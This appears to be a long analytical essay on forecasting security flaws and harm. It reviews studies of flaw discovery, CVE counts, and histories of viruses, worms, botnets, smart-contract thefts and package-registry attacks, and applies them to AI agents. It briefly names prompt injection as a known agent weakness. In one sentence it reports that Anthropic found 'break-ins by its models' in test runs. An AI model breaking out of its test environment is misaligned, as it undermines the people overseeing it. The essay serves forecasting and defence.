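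Two opposite expectations both sound reasonable. One is that people find the easy flaws first and developers fix them, so discovery slows down. Ordinary bugs follow this pattern, with reports peaking soon after release. The other is that attackers need time to learn how a program works, so discovery speeds up. Both can happen at once, because

*flaws found per month = flaws remaining × chance that someone finds a given flaw that month*

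Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each has a 1% chance of coming to light in a given month. That makes one discovery a month. A year later developers have fixed 11 flaws, but more people know the program and the chance has doubled to 2%, which makes about 1.8 discoveries a month. Discovery has sped up by almost 80%, although the program has fewer flaws than on the day of its release. (These numbers are invented.)

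### The quiet period after release

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues studied 700 releases of 38 popular products, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server. They counted only flaws for which someone had demonstrated a working attack. For each release, they compared the time from release to the first published flaw with the time from the first flaw to the second.

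In 431 releases, or 62%, the wait from release to the first flaw was longer than the wait from the first flaw to the second. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54, and 1.8 for major releases. Half of the releases went at least 110 days before their first flaw was found.

These figures need a baseline. If flaws came to light at a constant random rate, the first wait would be the longer one half the time, and the median ratio would be 1. Now suppose that the rate is *a* until the first flaw and *b* afterwards. Then

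share of releases with a longer first wait = *b*/(*a* + *b*)

median ratio of first wait to second = *b*/*a*

A share of 62% implies that *b* is 1.6 times *a*, which is close to the 1.54 given by the median ratio. The effect is moderate: discovery sped up by a little more than half after the first flaw, and in 38% of releases the first wait was not the longer one.

The evidence is also weaker than 700 independent cases would provide, because releases of the same product share code, so one flaw can be the first for several releases at once. If all 700 were independent, the gap between 62% and 50% would be about six standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. If only the 38 products count as independent, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The true number of standard errors is somewhere in between. The share was above 50% in six of the eight years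 that Clark and colleagues list, which makes pure chance less likely.

A quiet period can also appear without any lasting acceleration, because flaws tend to come in bursts. Suppose researchers publish two related flaws a day apart, once every 100 days. If a product is released on a random date, its first flaw will usually be published weeks later and its second a day after that, even though the long-run pace never changes. Clark and colleagues suggest that the second flaw may resemble the first, searchers may reuse the same tools, or the first discovery may attract other attackers, any of which would produce such bursts. But they also found a weaker version of the pattern between later flaws in some products, so part of the acceleration may last longer than a single burst.

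The results on reused code are better evidence that attackers learn. Of the first flaws found, 77% also affected earlier versions, so people had missed them at least once before. The median ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was in new code as when it was in inherited code, apparently because attackers who already knew the old code had a head start.

Some releases had no quiet period because they shipped with a flaw that was already public. When Clark and colleagues included these releases, the median first wait fell from 110 to 83 days and the median ratio fell to 1.0, which is what a constant rate of discovery would give. A forecaster should therefore not expect a quiet period for a new agent that ships with a known weakness, such as prompt injection.

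### Does the first wait predict the later pace?

Clark and colleagues call the wait for the first flaw a strong predictor of how fast later flaws arrive, but they don't report a correlation or test the prediction on new releases.

The wait for a product's first flaw is weak evidence of how often flaws arrive. If they arrive at a constant rate and the first takes 110 days, the 90% range for the true average wait runs from 37 days to almost six years. The waits in the study ran from one day to more than three years. Chance alone would produce roughly that spread among 700 independent releases with the same underlying rate, so the spread doesn't prove that products differ greatly. Products surely do differ, if only because more people search the popular ones for flaws, but these figures don't show how much of the difference a first wait can reveal.

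Windows XP shows that software with few flaws found in its first year can have many found later. Microsoft compared the 66 flaws found in Windows Vista's first year with 119 in XP and took the difference as a sign of better engineering. Clark and colleagues point out that XP had been on sale for six years by then, and that only 28 flaws were found in its own first year.

### Does searching use up the flaws?

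If discovery speeds up at first, it might still slow down later as the supply of flaws runs low. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), doubted that this happens fast enough to matter. His argument starts from the costs of publishing a flaw, since publication tells every attacker about it while many users have yet to install the fix. Let *p* be the chance that attackers would eventually have found the flaw themselves, *S* the cost of their secret attacks before anyone else noticed, and *A* the cost of attacks after publication. Publishing reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

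*p* × (*S* + *A*) > *A*

If *A* is €100,000 and *S* is €20,000, *p* has to be above 83%. *p* can be that high only if flaws are so few that different searchers keep finding the same ones. In that case, discovery should slow noticeably as developers fix those flaws.

Rescorla looked for a slowdown in the discovery of flaws in four operating systems, Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no clear trend in any. He then grouped flaws by the year developers had introduced them. Among flaws introduced from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline in discovery. Pooling all the data also showed a decline, with half of the remaining flaws being found about every three years, but he considered that estimate too favourable to the idea that searching uses up flaws.

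Discoveries of high-severity flaws declined slightly more slowly than discoveries of flaws in general. A forecaster therefore can't assume that people will find the worst flaws early.

Rescorla acknowledges that failing to find a decline does not show that the rate is constant. FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0 had been out for only about three years and had 39 and 51 known flaws, respectively. He also had no measure of how much effort went into finding flaws. If more people examined Windows NT each year as it spread, they could have kept finding flaws at a steady rate even as fewer remained.

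Ozment and Schechter answered him in *Milk or Wine* (2006) with better data on a single operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers have long made security a priority. They traced its flaws back through old versions of the code to find out when each had entered. Of 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years, 87 were already present in the May 1998 version, the study's starting point.

Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. In a fitted model, the rate fell from 0.051 a day at the start to 0.024 at the end. By the model's estimate, people had found 68% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42 still hidden. The decline was slow, and the median time before a flaw was found was at least 2.6 years.

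The decline was also hard to see at first. Grouping their counts by release gives 27 original flaws in roughly the first two years, 31 in the next two, 18 in the two after that, and 11 in the final year and a half. After four years, a forecaster comparing the first two years with the second two would have seen a slight rise. The decline became statistically significant only at the end of the sixth year.

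Ozment and Schechter could not measure search effort either, so some of the decline may come from people losing interest in old code. They chose OpenBSD because its developers look for flaws, and those developers had audited the code before the study began. The result is good evidence that the discovery of flaws can slow in a well-maintained system, but weaker evidence about products whose makers do less searching.

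In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They collected 263 OpenBSD flaws, 114 of them from after the earlier study. By those counts, reports fell from about 20 a year to 8. Flaws per line of code also fell in almost every OpenBSD release. But flaws per line of new code fluctuated with no clear trend, so the improvement came mainly from repairing old code.

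Recent releases look safer than they are because people have had less time to find their flaws. One in ten OpenBSD flaws lasted more than seven years before a fix. In Firefox, after years of declining counts, AI-assisted searching in 2026 found 271 old bugs that Mozilla fixed in a single release (Gamblin, 2026, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*). Discovery may slow because one search method has found most of what it can, then speed up when a better method arrives.

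### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source library that many websites and phones use to encrypt their connections. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read private keys and passwords from servers. By one estimate, it affected 24% to 55% of popular websites with encrypted connections.

OpenSSL averaged only 4 reported flaws a year before Heartbleed, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020). The average rose to 30.3 a year from 2014 to 2016, then fell to 7.3 from 2017 to 2019.

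These counts made OpenSSL look safer when it was neglected than when it was improving. Before Heartbleed, the project had no full-time developers and received about $2,000 a year in donations. By the end of 2014, it had 15 members, four of them paid to work full time. Outside funding also paid for a code audit, and the developers introduced code reviews and much more testing. Of the 91 flaws reported from 2014 to 2016, only 5 were in code written after Heartbleed, and the rest were older flaws that people had missed.

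The jump was smaller than it appears, because the early average covers 16 years, including some before the project began reporting flaws in 2002. In the last four years before Heartbleed, the average was 7.0, so reports rose about fourfold and then returned almost exactly to that level. The return is encouraging because the developers were still testing far more than before. The average severity score also fell, from 5.6 out of 10 before Heartbleed to 4.2 in the last period.

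Walden concludes that the number of known flaws is not a useful indicator of a project's security. The study covers only one project, chosen for its famous failure, so it can't establish that in general, but it does show that a low count may only mean that few people looked. Something similar happened with agents in 2026, when Anthropic found break-ins by its models only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its own test runs.

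### How many flaws do attackers use?

Most published flaws never appear in a known attack. The main public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each flaw a number. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of the flaws that attackers are known to have used. Gamblin reports that this list had 1,587 entries on May 1, 2026. On the same day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a model that estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw in the next 30 days, covered 329,934 flaws. CISA's list was about 0.5% of that number.

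The security company VulnCheck puts the share higher, at about 1.4%, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Both figures leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and newly published flaws have had little time to attract attackers. In both figures, a flaw used once also counts the same as one used against a million machines.

The share for agents may be similar. In the registry by Kumar and colleagues, 2 of 199 disclosed product flaws (1%) involved realized harm. But the registry has a separate category for events discovered through an attack, so the 1% excludes some cases that would raise it.

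Even if the share of flaws needing fast action stays small and steady, defenders have more work as the total grows. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that this share has held steady and that the burden of fixing these flaws has stayed flat, but both can't be true while the total grows. If attackers use 1.4% of flaws, they would use about 670 of the 48,150 published in 2025, and 1,400 if the total reached 100,000.

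The number could stay flat only if the share fell, as it should when the growth comes from cataloguing obscure old flaws. Gamblin forecast that GitHub and VulnCheck, the two organizations whose output had grown most, would add 10,800 entries from May to December. He expected only 69 of them, or 0.6%, to appear on CISA's list or have an EPSS score above 10%. Whether more flaws lead to more attacks therefore depends on where the extra flaws come from.

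### Forecasts of the number of flaws

Forecasters have had mixed success in predicting even the number of published flaws. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecast 41,000 to 50,000 for 2025, according to BetaNews' *Record-breaking number of vulnerabilities predicted for 2025* (2025). The actual count was 48,150, near the top of that range. The yearly forecast has an error of about 7.5%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*.

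The forecast for the next year was much less accurate. In February 2026, FIRST forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for the year, with a 90% range of 30,012 to 117,673. By June it expected about 66,000. The count passed the June figure in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*. VulnCheck's count reached 100,222 on November 13.

The wide range was more useful than either central figure, but the year's total may exceed it too. Even if the count passed 66,000 on September 1, the pace since then would bring the total to between 118,000 and 123,000, depending on the source of the count. Both figures are just above the top of the range.

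In May, Gamblin, who also works on FIRST's forecasts, reported that publications through April were 46% above forecast. He attributed nearly all of the excess to GitHub and VulnCheck cataloguing more flaws, many of them old. The size of the excess depends on the baseline. Gamblin used a February forecast of 43,757 for the year, but FIRST's published median, spread evenly over the year, gives about 19,500 for the first four months, only 4% below the actual 20,293.

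He then fitted a new model to daily counts since January 2020, which projected 65,632 for the year. He warned that this projection assumed no further change in how organizations published flaws. Publications then rose from about 170 a day in the first four months to more than 400 a day between May and mid-November. A VulnCheck researcher quoted by Cornelißen attributes most of this year's volume to AI-assisted searching.

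The error occurred despite more than six years of data, because the new search methods had changed what the count measured. A long record supports a long-range forecast only while people keep finding and cataloguing flaws in much the same way. A fall in the count can also be misleading, because it often means people were on holiday or ill, according to Help Net Security.

### Reading a quiet start or an early burst

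A lack of early flaws is stronger evidence that few will follow if capable people were looking for them. If they have searched a product steadily for *T* years and found nothing, the true rate of discovery is probably below 3/*T* flaws a year (the usual 95% limit for an event that hasn't happened yet). After six months without a discovery, that limit is still six a year, and allowing for the acceleration in Clark and colleagues' data raises it to about nine. If hardly anyone has searched, as was the case with OpenSSL, the lack of discoveries is almost no evidence that few will follow.

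A burst of early findings is easier to interpret when the amount of testing behind it is known. Suppose researchers spend 1,000 hours testing an office agent in its first year and find 10 flaws. The next year, after a well-publicized attack, they spend 6,000 hours and find 30. The count has tripled, but findings per 1,000 hours have halved, from 10 to 5. That would be a hopeful sign, provided that the later testers were as skilled and looked for the same kinds of flaws. Companies that pay for testing could publish the hours along with the findings.

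Without such figures, a forecaster should expect a burst to continue for a while. In OpenSSL it lasted about three years, and in OpenBSD a decline took even longer to become clear. Neither case justifies predicting that an agent will be safe next year just because its developers fixed many flaws this year.

To estimate the chance of an attack, a forecaster can start with the share of published flaws that attackers use. If researchers publish 50 flaws in a new agent product, a share of 0.5% gives about a 22% chance that attackers will use at least one of them, and a share of 1.4% gives about 51%. These estimates hold only if the flaws are independent and the product is typical. A widely used agent with access to payments would probably attract more attackers than the average entry in the catalogue, so its chance should be higher.

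## Which earlier software platforms went from early incidents to large harm?

Email, networked computers, connected devices and smart contracts all had security incidents years before they had very large losses. The gap ranged from about four years to almost thirteen. Attacks on package registries, from which programmers download shared code, have grown enormously since 2016, but the known losses are much smaller.

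"Large harm" here means estimated losses of at least $1 billion in a year, or an outage lasting hours at services with millions of users. The threshold is arbitrary, and the choice of each platform's first incident is partly arbitrary too. A forecaster can't use these five histories to estimate how often early incidents lead to large harm, because most of them are famous for what happened later. But they can help show how long the harm took to grow, and whether the growth came from more use, a higher incident rate or worse incidents.

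### Document and email viruses

Concept, the first virus to spread widely through Microsoft Word documents, appeared in mid-1995. Word documents can contain macros, small programs that automate tasks, and Word ran some of them as soon as a user opened the file. Concept used this feature to copy itself into the user's other documents. It had no destructive code. It spread only when people shared files, and about 16 million people used the internet at the end of 1995.

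Melissa followed in late March 1999. It was also a Word macro virus, but it used Microsoft Outlook to email itself to the first 50 entries in the user's address book. The messages overloaded mail servers, and some large companies shut down their email. Melissa's author accepted in a plea agreement that the virus had cost more than $80 million, while the research firm Computer Economics estimated the cost at $1.1 billion.

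In May 2000, the ILOVEYOU worm sent itself to everyone in each victim's address book and overwrote files on the victim's computer. Computer Economics put the cost at $8.75 billion. Such estimates depend on the assumed cost of an hour of disruption, but ILOVEYOU would still pass the $1 billion threshold if this one were eight times too high.

The infection rate is better documented than the cost, because ICSA Labs, which tested security products, surveyed organizations every year. *The Prevalence of Computer Viruses* (2000), a Stanford University student project, lists the survey's monthly infections per 1,000 PCs in January and February of each year: 10 in 1996, 21 in 1997, 32 in 1998, 80 in 1999 and 91 in 2000. The rate per machine rose ninefold in four years. The number of internet users grew about 15-fold over nearly the same period, to roughly 250 million. If the surveyed organizations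 were typical, total infections grew around 140-fold.

The project attributes the jump in 1999 partly to Melissa, but Melissa appeared a month after the survey period ended. The figure for 2000 also predates ILOVEYOU. A forecaster looking at the series in April 2000 would have seen growth in the infection rate slow from 150% to 14%, just before the most expensive outbreak until then. ILOVEYOU then caused nearly 80% of the year's incidents in the survey.

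The way viruses spread was a better warning. In 1999 more than half of infections came by email, up from 32% a year earlier, according to a summary of the survey in Linux Today's *ZDNet* (1999). The share from floppy disks fell from two-thirds to 39%. A virus sent by email could reach fifty people in seconds, while one on a floppy disk spread only when someone carried the disk to another computer.

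After 2000 the infection rate almost stopped rising. Datamation reports 108 infections per 1,000 machines a month in 2003, and TechNewsWorld's *Viruses on the Rise Despite Antivirus Software* gives 116 for 2004. Over that year the number of times a machine encountered a virus rose from 201 to 392 per 1,000 a month, so the share of encounters that led to an infection fell from 54% to 30%. (TechNewsWorld describes the rise in encounters as nearly 50%, which doesn't fit these numbers, but the share would have fallen on that figure too.)

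The antivirus companies McAfee and Trend Micro were among the survey's sponsors, according to CRN's *Virus Attacks, Resulting Damage Way Up Last Year* (2005). They had an interest in alarming results, which makes the flat infection rate more believable. In the same survey, the average cost of recovering from an outbreak was $130,000, 25% more than the year before, so severity was by then growing faster than the infection rate.

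Microsoft could remove much of the danger by changing what its programs did by default. In 2000 it released an Outlook update that blocked attachments containing programs and warned users when software tried to read the address book. Criminals returned to macros in the 2010s, but Microsoft did not start blocking them by default in files from the internet until 2022. The security company Proofpoint saw attackers' use of macro attachments fall by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, as Microsoft announced and introduced the changes, though many attackers switched to other file types.

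### Network worms

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone opening a file. It disabled about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, though the 6,000 figure was little more than a guess.

Almost thirteen years passed before a worm did large harm. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, lists several worms from those years that spread only to a limited extent, including WANK in 1989 and Ramen and Lion in early 2001. A forecaster in 2000 could have cited more than a decade of experience as evidence that worms were a minor problem.

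The Code Red worm used a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Researchers disclosed the flaw on June 18, 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the worm appeared on July 12. Each infected machine worked through the same list of addresses and mostly tried computers that other copies had already tried, so this version did little damage.

On July 19 a second version appeared that gave each machine a different random list. Moore and colleagues found it otherwise identical to the first. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. They cite an estimate that Code Red and Code Red II, an unrelated worm that attacked the same flaw in August, together cost $2.6 billion. The first version had therefore shown exactly how the attack would work a week in advance, but gave almost no idea of how large it would be.

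Users were slow to install the repair even after the outbreak. From July 24, Moore and colleagues checked 10,000 of the infected machines each day to see whether their owners had installed it. Despite heavy news coverage, the number of repaired machines rose by only about 1.5% a day in late July. The share of machines repaired jumped from 32% to 64% only after the worm started spreading again on August 1.

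Many owners probably didn't know they were at risk. Active infections rose at about eight in the morning and fell in the evening, although companies rarely switch off their web servers at night. Moore and colleagues concluded that many of the machines were office desktops running a web server without their users' knowledge, and they questioned turning on such software automatically.

Slammer, in January 2003, spread far faster. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Many networks began blocking its traffic within an hour, but by then it had long since run out of new machines to infect. Slammer had no destructive code, but its traffic alone caused cancelled flights, cash machine failures and trouble at an emergency call centre. Microsoft had released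 a patch about six months earlier.

The share of machines that a single worm infected fell sharply over these years. The Internet Systems Consortium counted about 126 million computers on the internet in mid-2001 and 172 million in early 2003. Morris's worm infected perhaps 10% of all machines on the internet, Code Red about 0.3% and Slammer about 0.04%. Yet Slammer did much more harm than Morris's worm, because the network had grown nearly 3,000-fold and airlines and banks had come to depend on it. Tracking only the share of machines infected would therefore have suggested a large improvement while the harm was growing.

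Large worms became less common after 2004. That August, Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that turned on a firewall by default, so worms could no longer reach most home computers directly. But later worms could still cause severe harm. In 2017, WannaCry disrupted British hospitals and NotPetya spread through company networks around the world, both using a flaw that Microsoft had already repaired. The White House estimated NotPetya's cost at $10 billion, about four times that of Code Red.

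### Connected devices

Cameras, video recorders and home routers are also computers, and many come with a factory-set password that the owner never changes. An attacker who takes over thousands of them has a botnet, a network of machines under remote control. The attacker can use it for a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which all the machines send traffic to one target until it fails.

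The Carna botnet of 2012 took over about 420,000 devices by trying default passwords. Its anonymous creator used it to map the internet rather than attack anyone. BASHLITE, a malware family, later used the same method, with 6 usernames and 14 passwords, to take over devices for DDoS attacks.

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, had a longer list of 62 username and password pairs and a faster way of finding devices. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked it for seven months, mainly by watching 4.7 million unused internet addresses for its attempts to spread. Mirai infected almost 65,000 devices in 20 hours and levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000. It briefly reached 600,000 in late November, after a new variant exploited a flaw in home routers.

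In September 2016, Mirai hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. An October attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted sites including Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably aiming at gaming services and that Dyn's other customers were bystanders. Much of the harm from the most damaging Mirai attack may therefore have been accidental, which makes its severity hard to predict from the attacker's aims.

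Mirai was not much bigger than Carna, so four years before Mirai there was already public evidence of both the method and the number of devices it could reach. Nobody yet knew whether anyone would use them to do harm.

By February 2017, Mirai had shrunk to about 100,000 devices. Deutsche Telekom had quickly repaired its customers' routers, and the number of infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network had fallen by 98.5%, which suggests the operator took action. But Mirai's creators had published its code in September 2016, and other criminals kept building new versions.

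The largest attacks have since grown about 50-fold. In November 2025, the Aisuru botnet and its offshoot Kimwolf produced an attack of 31.4 terabits (31,400 gigabits) per second, according to The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026). Growth was at most 31-fold measured from Mirai's attack on the hosting company OVH, which was over one terabit per second according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. Attack sizes jumped in 2025, when the record was nearly six times the largest attack of 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026).

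Both the number of hijacked devices and the traffic from each one have increased. If 250,000 devices took part in the attack on Krebs, each sent about 2.5 megabits per second. Cloudflare estimates that Aisuru had one to four million devices. If all of them took part in the record attack, each sent 8 to 31 megabits per second, roughly 3 to 13 times as much. Faster home internet connections are a likely reason.

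The share of connected devices under attackers' control may have changed little. At its peak, Mirai had infected about 0.009% of the 6.4 billion connected devices that the research firm Gartner estimated for 2016. By March 2026, four large botnets had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). That is about 0.014% of the roughly 21 billion devices that another firm, IoT Analytics, counted in 2025. The two firms define a connected device differently, so the rise in share may not be real.

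Some estimates of botnet size are much higher. TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks* (2026) reports that one botnet grew from 1.33 million to 13.5 million devices in about a year, according to the security company Qrator Labs. Such counts are often too high because one device can use many internet addresses over time. Moore and colleagues saw Code Red coming from two million addresses over two weeks, but from no more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period.

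A record attack also doesn't necessarily do record harm. The attack in November 2025 lasted 35 seconds, and Cloudflare, which shields websites from such traffic, blocked it automatically. Mirai's attack on Dyn was far smaller but did more visible damage. The Justice Department says some victims of the four botnets lost tens of thousands of dollars each, but it gives no total. The botnets' roughly 316,000 attack commands are a poor basis for calculating one, because some may be repeats. When Antonakakis and colleagues merged Mirai's repeated commands, they found that 64,000 commands amounted to 15,194 separate attacks.

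American, Canadian and German authorities acted against the four botnets on March 19, 2026. Cloudflare (2026) counted 130 attacks above one terabit per second in the first quarter of the year, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. It suggests that the police action may explain the fall in the third quarter, but the action would then have taken at least three months to have this effect, after a sixfold rise in the second quarter. The fall may also be due to a change in attackers' methods. They had begun to bounce traffic off badly configured servers, and one technique of this kind almost disappeared in the third quarter.

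Smaller attacks kept increasing. Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million attacks on networks in the third quarter, about three times as many as a year earlier. The security company Netscout found that DDoS attacks overall rose by only about a quarter in the first half of 2026, but the largest ones increased 14-fold, according to Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026). The two companies protect different customers, so neither total covers the whole internet.

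Mirai's code is still in use ten years after its release. The traffic that Cloudflare classed as Mirai in August 2026 made up about a fifth of all the network attack traffic it blocked that quarter. Better passwords have not solved the problem, because the Kimwolf botnet spread largely through cheap Android television boxes, often using software that gave outsiders a route into home networks.

### Smart contracts

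A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to its own code. The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, raised about $150 million in the spring of 2016. On June 17, an attacker took 3.6 million ether (Ethereum's currency), then worth more than $50 million.

The theft was possible because the DAO's contract sent an investor's withdrawal before reducing the investor's balance. The attacker's own contract responded to each payment by requesting another. For example, if the attacker had a balance of 10, the DAO would pay 10, receive a new request while the balance was still 10, and pay again. Reducing the balance before sending the money would have prevented this.

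The attacker took nearly a third of the fund, or more than 4% of all ether. In July, most of the Ethereum community adopted a revised version of the blockchain that returned the money, so the final loss was much smaller than the theft.

Thefts from decentralized finance, the lending and trading services built on smart contracts, grew when far more money entered those services. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reported thefts of $162 million in 2020, $2.3 billion in 2021 and $3.1 billion in 2022. They fell to $1.1 billion in 2023.

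The loss per dollar changed much less. According to DefiLlama, which tracks these services, they held less than $1 billion at the start of 2020, about $16 billion a year later and about $170 billion at the start of 2022. The figure then fell to about $39 billion by the end of 2022 and recovered to about $54 billion by the end of 2023. Dividing each year's thefts by the average of its opening and closing amounts gives:

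2020: 0.16/8 ≈ 2%

2021: 2.3/93 ≈ 2.5%

2022: 3.1/105 ≈ 3%

2023: 1.1/47 ≈ 2.3%

Thefts rose about 19-fold from 2020 to 2022, but thefts as a share of the money held rose by only about half. This share is a rough estimate because it uses the average of the money held at the start and end of each year, and those amounts changed quickly. The 2022 thefts were 1.8% of the money held at the start of that year and 8% of the money held at the end. Still, most of the increase in thefts clearly came from growth in the amount of money held.

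The rate has probably fallen since. In December 2025 Chainalysis reported that thefts from these services had stayed low even though money had returned to them. If thefts were no higher than in 2023 while the services held more than $100 billion, the rate was about 1% or less. Developers had learned from earlier thefts, and some safeguards had become automatic. For example, since late 2020 the main programming language for Ethereum contracts has by default stopped any calculation whose result is too large to store.

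Attackers also stole money without exploiting flaws in contract code, so a forecaster who tracked only those flaws would have missed two large thefts. In 2022, thieves took about $620 million from Ronin, a service that moved money between blockchains, by stealing the keys that approved transfers. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit after altering the web page where employees approved payments.

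### Package registries

Most software includes packages, pieces of code that programmers download from public registries. The largest registry, npm, is for JavaScript and grew from roughly 250,000 packages in early 2016 to more than three million by 2025.

The first notable incident, in March 2016, did not involve an attacker. A developer withdrew left-pad, an 11-line package that added spaces to text, from the npm registry. Thousands of other projects depended on it, often indirectly, and could no longer be built. The registry restored the package within hours.

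Deliberate attacks soon followed. In 2017 someone published packages with names almost identical to popular ones, hoping programmers would mistype a name and install them. In July 2018, attackers used a developer's stolen login to add password-stealing code to eslint-scope, a package for checking code. Later that year, a volunteer who had taken over the popular package event-stream added code to steal cryptocurrency from one wallet program.

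In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud made such attacks spread by themselves. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for login credentials. It used any npm credentials it found to publish infected versions of that programmer's own packages, which then infected the computers of people who installed them. It compromised more than 500 packages. A second version in November reached several hundred more and exposed stolen secrets in over 25,000 public GitHub projects. The related campaigns of May and June 2026, described earlier, reached Red Hat and Microsoft code.

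The publicly reported financial losses are small by comparison. The cryptocurrency company Trust Wallet lost about $8.5 million in December 2025 and linked the theft to the November outbreak. A week before the first worm, attackers compromised 18 npm packages with more than two billion combined weekly downloads. They apparently stole less than $1,000, because developers noticed the change within hours. The reach of an attack on a registry is therefore a very poor guide to its financial cost.

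Nobody publishes the number of malicious installations, so we can't calculate a rate per download. The first Shai-Hulud outbreak affected about one in 6,000 packages, but some of the affected packages had millions of users and others had almost none.

Shai-Hulud's code could run during installation because npm ran packages' installation scripts by default. A rival program, pnpm, had stopped doing so in January 2025. GitHub, which owns npm, responded to the worm by cancelling old long-lived login tokens and making new ones expire sooner. These changes probably made stolen credentials less useful, but the 2026 campaigns happened after GitHub made them.

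### Long waits, familiar attacks and unsafe defaults

The five histories compare as follows:

| Platform | First notable incident | First large harm | Wait | Highest known peak | Rate per machine or dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and email | Concept, 1995 | Melissa, 1999, or ILOVEYOU, 2000 | 4–5 years | ILOVEYOU, $8.75 billion | infections up ninefold from 1996 to 2000, then nearly flat |
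| Networked computers | Morris's worm, 1988 | Code Red, 2001 | almost 13 years | NotPetya, 2017, $10 billion | share infected by one worm fell from about 10% (1988) to 0.04% (2003) |
| Connected devices | Carna, 2012 | Mirai, 2016 | 4 years | 31.4 terabits per second, 2025; cost unknown | about 0.01% of devices infected in both 2016 and 2026 |
| Smart contracts | The DAO, 2016 | thefts of 2021 | 5 years | $3.1 billion, 2022 | 2–3% of money stolen per year from 2020 to 2023, probably less since |
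| Package registries | left-pad, 2016 | none documented | over 10 years so far | more than 500 packages in one outbreak, 2025; total cost unknown | unknown |

None of the five platforms led to large harm within two years of its first notable incident. Email and connected devices did within five years, and smart contracts did a few months after the five-year mark. Two years without large harm would therefore have been weak evidence about whether it would occur within five.

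These waits depend on the threshold and on which incident starts the count. With a threshold of $100 million instead of $1 billion, the wait for smart contracts would have been 17 months, ending in November 2017, when a user accidentally disabled a shared contract and permanently locked up about $150 million of ether. Counting from BASHLITE instead of Carna would halve the wait for connected devices.

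Growth in use explains more of the later harm than growth in the incident rate. Email is the clearest exception, since infections per machine and the number of machines both rose steeply. For network worms and smart contracts, the incident rate stayed flat or fell. A forecaster who predicted this correctly would still have badly underestimated the harm without also forecasting how many machines or how much money would be at risk.

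The early incidents were a good guide to the method of later attacks but a poor guide to their size. Melissa used macros as Concept had, Mirai guessed default passwords as Carna had, and Shai-Hulud depended on stolen developer logins like those in the 2018 attack. Size was often hard to predict because a small technical change made the attack spread much faster. Melissa added automatic mailing, Code Red's second version picked addresses differently, and Shai-Hulud published its own copies. So a forecaster looking at a new platform should ask whether an attack that now needs a person at each step could be automated.

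Unsafe defaults turned individual flaws into mass incidents. By default, Word ran macros, Windows computers ran web servers that their owners hadn't asked for, cameras used known passwords, and npm ran installation scripts. In each case, the vendor could protect far more people by changing one setting than by asking millions of users to be careful.

But vendors often changed defaults only after a disaster, and a new default helps only the machines that receive it. Microsoft could send the Windows XP firewall to existing computers as an update, while many cheap cameras never receive updates. Forecasters should lower their estimate of future incidents when a safer default reaches the products people already use, not when the vendor announces it.

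## Where did feared attacks stay rare, and what base rate does the record give?

Mobile phones, Mac computers, cars and implanted medical devices all had widely reported attacks or demonstrations at least ten years ago. None has had a documented year of attacks costing $1 billion. Adding them to the five earlier platforms gives nine cases. Four led to large harm, but only two within five years.

### The phone epidemic that never came

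Cabir, the first worm for smartphones, appeared in June 2004. It copied itself over Bluetooth to phones a few meters away and did no damage beyond draining the battery. Naraine (2005) reported in *Cell Phone Viruses* that experts "immediately predicted a coming wave" of phone malware.

Two years after the first mobile phone virus appeared, there were more than 300 kinds of phone malware. In *Malware Goes Mobile*, Hypponen (2006) warned that it could become a bigger problem than PC malware unless phone makers, network operators and users worked together to stop it. His employer sold antivirus software for phones, but a few months earlier he had thought the malware problem was unlikely to get as bad on phones as on PCs, according to ZDNet Australia's *First mobile phone virus nears 2nd birthday* (2006).

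Some phones really were infected. In 2007 Hypponen described an operator with 14 million customers and more than 8,000 infected devices, or about 0.06%.

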